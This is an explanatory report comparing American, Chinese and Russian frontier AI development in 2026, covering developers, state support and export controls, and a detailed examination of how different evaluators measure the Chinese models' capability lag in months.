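# Chinese and Russian AI development compared with American: capability gaps, state support, talent and safety

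## Who builds advanced AI in China, Russia and the United States

Companies in the United States build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Chinese companies build models that trail the American ones by some months, and in Russia a state-controlled bank and an internet company build models that trail the Chinese ones. General-purpose models learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from summarising a contract to writing software. Researchers call the most capable models at any given date frontier models. Models lose this status quickly. OpenAI's o1, for example, was a frontier model at the start of 2025 but is not one now.

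### How developers make a frontier model

A model consists of weights, or parameters, which are numbers that set how strongly its simple processing units act on one another. A model often has hundreds of billions of them, and training means adjusting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to shape, describes six stages of development, two of which, pretraining and post-training, produce the model itself.

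In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify, such as a correct sum or a program that runs. In this stage they also train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

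All of this requires computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from AI accelerators. These chips do many simple calculations at once, and they include graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia and Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published unusually full figures for its DeepSeek-V3 model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in just under two months, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a total of 2.664 million chip-hours. Lengthening the texts that the model can handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million, excluding DeepSeek's earlier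 research and its trials of other designs, algorithms and data. This figure is not comparable with Bengio and colleagues' estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system, which covers everything a developer must acquire to build one from scratch, including data and specialised staff.

Post-training has mattered more since then. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes what DeepSeek did next with the V3 base model. DeepSeek gave the model problems with known answers and rewarded correct final results, without judging the steps in between. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, because it increasingly checked and revised its own working. The output of this first version, R1-Zero,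 was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. Further rounds of training on examples and human preferences turned it into DeepSeek-R1. Because models of this kind write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, they need more compute for each question, so a chip shortage affects a developer's daily service as well as its training.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a cheaper way to gain ability. DeepSeek used its own R1 series to teach V3 to reason this way, and the whole post-training run cost about $10,000 in chip time. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation cannot push the frontier forward because it needs a stronger teacher. It can spread abilities fast, though, even from models that their owners keep private. Whether Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale without permission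 is disputed. The FBI and two other US agencies accused them of it in September 2026 and Beijing rejected the accusation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse and cut off customers. Most of China's leading developers release their best models as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and retrain. This greatly helps researchers with little money and firms that do not want to send their data to someone else's servers. But a skilled user can also train the safeguards out of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. When one of these models matches an American model from half a year earlier, that level of ability becomes available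 to anyone, without safeguards the developer can enforce.

### The developers

Gul (2026) wrote in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of developers. DeepSeek began as a side project of a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model called LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips.

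| Country | Developer | Models | Kind of organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | Claude | AI company |
| United States | OpenAI | GPT | AI company |
| United States | Google | Gemini | Technology group |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V and R series | Start-up owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer |
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi | Start-up |
| China | Z.ai (also Zhipu or Knowledge Atlas) | GLM | Start-up from Tsinghua University |
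| China | Alibaba | Qwen | Technology group |
| China | ByteDance | Doubao, Seedance | Technology group, owner of TikTok |
| Russia | Sber (Sberbank) | GigaChat | State-controlled bank |
| Russia | Yandex | Alice AI | Internet company |

Gul considers China's large number of AI developers a strength, because China can stay competitive even if one or two of them fail. However, 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity much concerned with AI risk, reports in *China’s AI runs on American chips* that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. It uses these figures to argue that China keeps up only with American help.

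Sber and Yandex are the main developers of advanced AI in Russia, and each disputes the other's standing. Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in July 2026 that only Sber had a fully Russian large model and that Yandex had merely retrained Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex denied this. In September Yandex announced Alice AI Foundation, an 80-billion-parameter model that it says it trained from scratch, and published the weights. The Moscow business daily Ведомости (Vedomosti) reported in *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (2026) that Sber's spokesman praised the engineers but classed the model as "compact".

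### What the state does in each country

The phrase "state AI development" suggests government laboratories. In none of the three countries do government laboratories build the leading models.

In China, private companies build advanced AI within a government plan. The plan, issued in 2017 by the State Council, China's cabinet, divides responsibilities under the heading "Market-Dominant". Companies choose the technology and lead on product standards, while the government plans, guides, supports, regulates and handles security. The plan also commits the state to concentrating its forces on major undertakings, which gives officials wide scope to direct development. In practice, the distinction between public and private can be unclear, as with Z.ai, which came out of a state university.

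The Russian state is much more closely involved in AI development. It controls Sber, the country's leading developer, and the president gives the bank instructions. At the start of 2025, Vladimir Putin ordered the government and Sber to work with China on AI research, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. A law in force since September 2026 also classifies Russian models by how much foreign material they contain.

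American developers rely on private capital and have far more of it than Chinese or Russian ones. OpenAI alone raised over $6 billion in 2024, while all Russian AI companies together attracted about $30 million in venture funding. The US government has helped its companies by removing obstacles for them and hindering their foreign rivals. Stargate, the $500 billion AI infrastructure programme that President Donald Trump announced in January 2025, was to be funded by private investors. The main American tool against rivals is export controls, which ban the sale of technology to particular countries or require a licence for it.

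### From the Chinese plan to the DeepSeek shock, 2017–2025

On 20 July 2017, China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council wanted Chinese AI to match that of the most advanced countries by 2020 and some Chinese technologies to lead the world by 2025. By 2030, it wanted China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It acknowledged that China lacked core algorithms and high-end chips, among other things, and had far less top talent than it needed.

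Six weeks later, on 1 September 2017, Putin told students at the start of the Russian school year that whoever leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world". In the same speech, he warned that a monopoly by anyone would be "strongly undesirable" and promised to share Russian know-how, according to Associated Press' *Putin* (2017). People have quoted the "ruler" line ever since as a declaration of intent, but Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, cautioned against reading it as a plan for conquest. On 10 October 2019, Putin approved by decree a national AI strategy running to 2030 and told the government to provide for it in each federal budget. The decree is available in English as CSET's *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019).

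China and Russia both lost free access to the best chips in 2022, for different reasons. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February, the United States banned sales of semiconductors and other high technology to Russia. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan imposed similar bans, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that had made some of the leading Russian-designed chips, stopped exporting to Russia. Russian developers could no longer buy Nvidia's accelerators directly. In October, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI accelerators and the equipment to make them. These controls were narrower than those on Russia, and Nvidia responded by making slower versions of its accelerators for Chinese customers, including the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3.

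DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with open weights and a free chatbot app that ran on it. By Monday 27 January the app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's American store, and investors sold technology shares around the world. Nvidia fell by just under 17% and lost $593 billion in market value (Bloomberg counted $589 billion), more than double the previous one-day record for any company on Wall Street. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. An index of semiconductor companies fell 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020, according to *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, an agency report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Sellers reasoned that if a small Chinese company could train a strong model for a few million dollars, the world might need fewer chips, power stations and data centres than the market had assumed.

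That reasoning relied on a weak figure. The often-repeated $6 million matches the rental value of the final training run for V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, and excludes the research that made the run possible. R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). But OpenAI had first released a version of o1 in September 2024, so R1 at its best matched an American model that was about four months old. The release proved that a Chinese developer with second-rank chips could follow closely and cheaply, but it was much weaker evidence that one could lead. The impression that China is about to overtake the United States has lasted, and many people are "still living in the DeepSeek shock", as Qian put it in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, although evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind.

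### The order in December 2026

American models lead Chinese and Russian ones. In late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis computes from many benchmarks, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Because index points are hard to interpret, analysts usually express the gap as the age in months of the American model that a Chinese one matches. A recent estimate, from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, is six to seven months. The figure most often quoted for Russia comes from Gref, who runs the company that makes GigaChat and so has reason to understate the gap. In September 2026 he put Russian models about half a year behind Chinese ones and blamed a lack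 of computing power, according to Life.ru's *Греф* (2026). The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, has conceded that neither GigaChat nor Yandex's models can compete with the leading American ones, according to RTVI's *России предрекли "катастрофическое" отставание в сфере ИИ*.

Few people dispute how the three countries rank, but they disagree about the size of the gaps and even more about the causes: how much of the Chinese and Russian lag comes from missing chips, how much from money or the loss of trained people, and how much larger it would be without copying from American models. These questions also matter for safety, because American developers and politicians regularly cite foreign competition as the reason they cannot slow down. If that is right, safety practices should weaken when a rival comes close. By late 2026, developers' published rules and the results of tests on their models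 provided enough evidence to check whether this had happened.

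## DeepSeek V4 Pro: measuring a lag in months

On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro, the successor to its V3 series, and published the weights. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3. Much of the engineering went into handling long inputs. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 when the input is a million tokens long.

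The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* described investors' reaction as muted this time and the model as not competitive with the American frontier. Within about a week of the release, estimates of its lag ranged from two to eight months.

The longest estimate came from an evaluation published on 1 May by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

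### How CAISI turns test results into months

Percentage scores from different benchmarks do not combine well, because five points may mean almost nothing on an easy test but a lot on a very hard one. CAISI therefore borrowed from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory uses a record of which students answered which questions correctly to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

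Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A model whose ability is one unit higher solves it 73% of the time, and one three units higher, 95%. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, choosing the values of θ and δ that best reproduced the passes and failures. It weighted five fields equally (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and weighted the benchmarks within each field equally.

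Under this formula, the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI reports abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success and a 200-point lead means roughly three times.

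OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the day before V4 Pro, scored 1260 on this scale and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of success on any given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). GPT-5.5 should solve a task 43% of the time if V4 Pro solves it 5% of the time, and 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time. If V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 99% of the time, and the difference is hard to notice. Both ratings have a margin of error of 28 points, which puts the true odds ratio between 11 and 18 if the two errors are independent.

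CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI's trend lines for the best American and best Chinese models since then are also roughly eight months apart.

### Level in mathematics, far behind on new problems

CAISI reported results for V4 Pro and three American models on nine benchmarks. Two were held-out benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

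| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
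| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (held-out) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held-out) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| **Overall rating** | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

In mathematics, V4 Pro is almost level with GPT-5.5 and ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On science questions and software repair, it trails GPT-5.5 by five to seven points. On the other three tests, the gap is 33 to 39 points, and V4 Pro performs much like GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model.

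These percentages look closer together than a 14-fold advantage in odds would suggest because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Going from 44% to 78% on PortBench, for example, multiplies the odds of success by only about 4.5. Suppose V4 Pro solves 90% of the tasks in the easy half of a test and 10% in the hard half, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve 99% of the easy half and 61% of the hard half, for an average of 80%. These averages are close to the models' scores on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

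A uniform advantage fits the mathematics results less well, since the two models are nearly tied there. CAISI's formula gives each model a single ability for all kinds of work, but V4 Pro's abilities are uneven. Its rating of 800 is a compromise between mathematics, where it matches the frontier, and fields where it is far behind. The rating also depends on how the tests are weighted. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each in the table, and software engineering has two. Under the equal-fields rule, CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench would account for half the weight of these nine tests, and the three mathematics contests together would account for a fifth.

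### Why DeepSeek's results suggested two months

CAISI also looked at DeepSeek's published scores and concluded that, on those, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The two-month figure comes from this comparison. DeepSeek never claimed it, and its technical report put V4 Pro roughly 3 to 6 months behind the frontier in reasoning. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* commented that the lag felt longer than that.

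The choice of tests explains most of the difference between CAISI's two estimates. DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on 21 benchmarks. V4 Pro scored higher on eight, mostly in mathematics, programming contests and factual recall, and trailed by a point or less on several others. But DeepSeek did not include ARC-AGI-2, PortBench or CAISI's hacking test, and V4 Pro did badly on all three.

CAISI and DeepSeek both tested V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified, so their results can be compared directly. On GPQA-Diamond, both report about 90%. CAISI reproduced this result to rule out a mistake in how it was running the model. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reports 80.6% and CAISI 74%, while Opus 4.6 drops less, from 80.8% in DeepSeek's table to 79% in CAISI's. A model works through many steps with software tools on this test, so its tools and token budget affect the score. CAISI gave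 every model the same tools and budget, while DeepSeek used its own set-up for V4 Pro and allowed up to 500 steps. Both choices are reasonable, but DeepSeek's is more likely to produce its own model's best score.

V4 Pro may also do better on public benchmarks because their questions were in its training data, or because its developer tuned it towards a known type of test. Either would raise its public scores but not its held-out ones. V4 Pro's results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the two held-out tests are also among the hardest. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, shows the same drop from GPQA-Diamond to PortBench.

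DeepSeek's most informative test is its private benchmark of 30 programming tasks, chosen from about 200 difficult ones that its engineers supplied from their own work. V4 Pro passed 67% of the 30 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 47%, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 70%, or 73% when it reasoned before answering. The 67% and 70% scores differ by a single task. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so by DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about five months behind on private work of this kind.

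### Two ways to count the months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has measured the gap between the two countries over a much longer period. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on which GPT-5 has 150 points. Around the turn of 2026, Epoch AI compared the best American and Chinese models for every day since 2023. An American model had held the top score throughout. Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. The gap was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, 14 months after its release.

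Epoch AI and CAISI measure the lag from different dates. CAISI counts from the day the matching American model came out. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the best American model was still no better than the Chinese one, treating scores within one point as equal. Epoch AI's method therefore tends to give shorter lags, even when both methods pick the same matching model.

In the ECI data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, V4 Pro scores 149.2, just below GPT-5. Counting from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 gives a lag of eight and a half months. Epoch AI's rule, which allows a one-point tolerance, counts from 7 October, when GPT-5 Pro took the lead with 150.3, and gives six and a half months. GPT-5 Pro is outside that tolerance by only a twentieth of a point. If it were inside, the rule would count from mid-November and give a lag of about five months. The 90% confidence interval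 for V4 Pro runs from 147.5 to 151.2, so the data are not precise enough to show which lag is right.

A third way to estimate the lag is to divide the gap in scores by the frontier's rate of progress. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 9.4 ECI points, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the gap equals about eight months of progress.

These calculations also depend on the date. The lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. CAISI measured it at a launch, when it is normally short, while Epoch AI's seven months is an average over time. V4 Pro may have narrowed the national gap very little, since Epoch AI gives slightly higher scores to two Chinese models released earlier the same month, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 (151.0) and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 (150.9). The differences are within the margin of error. CAISI called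 V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but models it had not evaluated may be more capable.

In a further analysis, covering January to May 2026, Epoch AI found a much shorter lag, with the best open-weight models trailing the best closed ones by four months on average. This is close to a comparison between China and the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. But the analysis used a lenient test for catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When it required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap over the same period was eight points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months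 apart.

The better-founded estimates of V4 Pro's lag fall between five and nine months. The two-month figure relies on DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks, which DeepSeek itself did not take at face value.

### How 3% and eight months can both be true

Other well-known estimates make the gap sound negligible. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the American lead had "effectively closed". According to the Indian business newspaper Mint, Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October 2026 that Chinese models trailed by only 3%.

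Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 the top American model there, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford divided the 39-point difference by the Chinese model's rating to get 2.7%. Arena's ratings work like Elo ratings, so a 39-point lead means voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure means very little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the gap would become 8.4%, but people would vote exactly as before. The same calculation with CAISI's ratings would give GPT-5.5 a 57.5% lead over V4 Pro.

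Arena rankings also depend on what people ask. If two models both answer an everyday question well, voters choose by style, and a large difference in ability on hard problems does not affect the vote. V4 Pro wins some comparisons of this type. In DeepSeek's tests of practical writing in Chinese, judges preferred it to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 62.7% to 34.1%. In 30 Chinese office tasks, blind assessors rated it equal to or better than Opus 4.6 in 63% of cases. These are the developer's own tests, but the result is plausible, and CAISI's suite contains no prose writing in any language. PortBench may be irrelevant to someone who wants a model to draft letters in Chinese. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can adapt their models to Arena, in which case a high position there partly measures the adaptation.

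Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap with LiveBench, a benchmark of questions with checkable answers. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a newer model released in September 2026, scored 81.1 and ranked sixth in the world. Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a lead of 2.3 points, or about 3%. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. Newer Chinese models had improved, but a gap on a 100-point test also tends to shrink as the leader runs out of points to gain, which AI researchers call saturation.

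CAISI's table shows how strong this effect can be. On the three mathematics contests, GPT-5.5 averages 98.3% and V4 Pro 96.3%, which is 2% lower. On the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the averages are 76% and 41%, a difference of 46%. Only the questions differ between the two comparisons. Some questions are also invalid. Stanford HAI reports a review of nine widely used benchmarks that found invalid questions at rates from 2% to 42%, so even a perfect model may score well below 100% on some tests.

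Converting a percentage gap into months requires knowing how quickly the frontier has been rising on the same test. Near the top of a saturated test, American models may need half a year to gain two or three points. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 6% on ECI, which corresponds to the eight-month lag at the pace the index has been rising.

| Source | Models compared | Yardstick | Gap | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
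| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and US models | Item-response rating | 8 months | Heavy weight on a few hard tests |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, April 2026 | V4 Pro and US models | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | 3 to 6 months | Developer's choice of tests and set-up |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Best Chinese and best US model each day | ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | One-point tolerance shortens the lag |
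| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed model | ECI | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule | Lenient test for catching up |
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | Best Chinese and best US model | Arena votes | 39 points, or 2.7% | Style and easy questions |
| Bloomberg Intelligence in Mint, October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model | LiveBench | 2.3 points, or 3% | A single test, with little room at the top |

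### The case against CAISI's figure

Critics of the eight-month estimate point out that a US government body is grading a rival country's product, partly with tests that nobody else can inspect. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the controls on chip exports to China and so has an interest in the result. It is not obvious which result would suit the department, because a wide gap suggests that the controls are working and a narrow one is an argument for tightening them.

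CAISI replies that it committed to the whole suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks based on the results. If so, it cannot have tried 30 tests and published the nine that made V4 Pro look worst. But an evaluator can make such a commitment and still choose, before it starts, the kinds of test on which it expects Chinese models to struggle. The suite also changes between evaluations. When CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it used eight benchmarks, which did not include PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 or the current hacking test.

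That earlier evaluation is still evidence in CAISI's favour, because its hacking tests were public. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on a mathematics contest, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but 40.0% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, far below GPT-5's 73.5%. This is the same pattern as V4 Pro's, found without secret questions. Epoch AI, which has no access to PortBench and no part in export policy, also places V4 Pro next to GPT-5.

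CAISI's methods give more reason for doubt than its motives. V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking test is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used the item-response formula to estimate the rest. PortBench gives partial credit, while the formula in CAISI's appendix assumes that every answer is right or wrong, and the published summary does not explain how CAISI handled the difference. CAISI promised fuller accounts of both PortBench and its method. An error of a month or two in the estimated lag, in either direction, would not be surprising.

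### Price and unreleased models

A lag in months leaves out cost, which is where V4 Pro is strongest. CAISI found only one American model similar to V4 Pro in both ability and price, GPT-5.4 mini, and compared the cost of running each on tasks that both had solved. Across seven benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, and it was cheaper on five. A business that needs only GPT-5's level of ability may care more about cost than about the frontier.

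The larger omission is models that outsiders cannot test. CAISI's trend lines cover only publicly released models, and Epoch AI scores a model only when enough of its benchmark results are public. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimates may understate the gap. Chinese developers may also hold models back, and no public data show who holds back more.

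Even for released models, the release date can be misleading. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. When Epoch AI calculated the lag around the turn of 2026, no Chinese model had yet overtaken o3. The lag was then more than eight months from the release and about a year from the announcement, although the version OpenAI released was not necessarily the one it had first shown. The release date matters for misuse, since the public cannot misuse a model it cannot reach. But estimating how long an American developer could pause before a Chinese one caught up requires comparing the companies' internal models.

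## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: how the gap moved during 2026

Within three months of V4 Pro's release, two other Chinese models convinced many people that China had caught up. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. K3 briefly ranked third in the world on a widely followed index. Government testers in the United States and Britain placed both models months behind the best American models, and by late November published estimates of the gap were growing again.

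### GLM-5.2: the developer's claim and two government tests

Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 when all three models used similar numbers of tokens. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 less than three weeks before GLM-5.2 came out. If Z.ai was right, it had almost caught up with a leading American developer in coding.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 8 July, was less favourable. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. That is a lag of six months, compared with eight for V4 Pro. The lag was four months on hacking tasks, where GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

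| Benchmark | Field | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 98.6% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95.5% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 97.8% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74.5% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
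| PortBench (held-out) | Software | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 39.3% | 48.4% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench | Hacking | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |

The last column shows Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic gave to a limited group of organisations in April 2026. GLM-5.2 matches both American models in mathematics and is close to them in science, but it is far behind in software and hacking, much as V4 Pro was.

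CAISI based its reply to Z.ai on PortBench, its private software test, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%. Opus 4.6, which is older than either model Z.ai named, had scored 60% in CAISI's May evaluation. GLM-5.2 also did no better than V4 Pro (43.8%), so the test shows no Chinese progress over two months. The public SWE-Bench Verified does not support Z.ai's claim either, since Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 there by 12 points.

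The near-ties in mathematics are less informative than they look. CAISI ran those tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplies, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower. That drop is larger than any difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on the three contests.

In mid-July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first public study of the gap in hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The study used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill. Of these, 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners and eight suited experts. Each model had five attempts at every task. The second was a group of simulated company networks, in which a model had to carry out a long attack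 by itself. UK AISI published detailed results for one network, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours to finish. Each model tried it ten times.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like the best American models from four months earlier at all four difficulty levels, and V4 Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

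V4 Pro does not quite fit the new range. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking, so V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months on that test. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few networks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or fails to keep a long plan going. UK AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. At list prices, a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

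Some readers took the study as proof that the gap was about to close. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, reasoned that a gap that had shrunk from ten months to four would soon disappear. But ten months was the longest lag of 2025, and four months was the shortest of 2026. His reasoning also overlooks that GLM-5.2 matched American models from February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Those jumps came in April, and UK AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

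### Kimi K3's rankings and test results

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4 Pro, and was by far the largest open-weight model. Within hours of its launch it took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard, which no Chinese model had led before. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index it came third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were five weeks and one week old. In the results Moonshot published for 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

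In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated K3's lag as about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's ECI. The ECI figure was preliminary because it was based on the few results available in the first days. Artificial Analysis gave 58% of the weight to short programming tasks and agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps with software tools, and K3 is strong at both. ECI takes account of how hard each benchmark is, and K3 did badly on one of the hardest, a set of advanced mathematics problems called FrontierMath, where it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks contained no hacking tests and hardly any mathematics.

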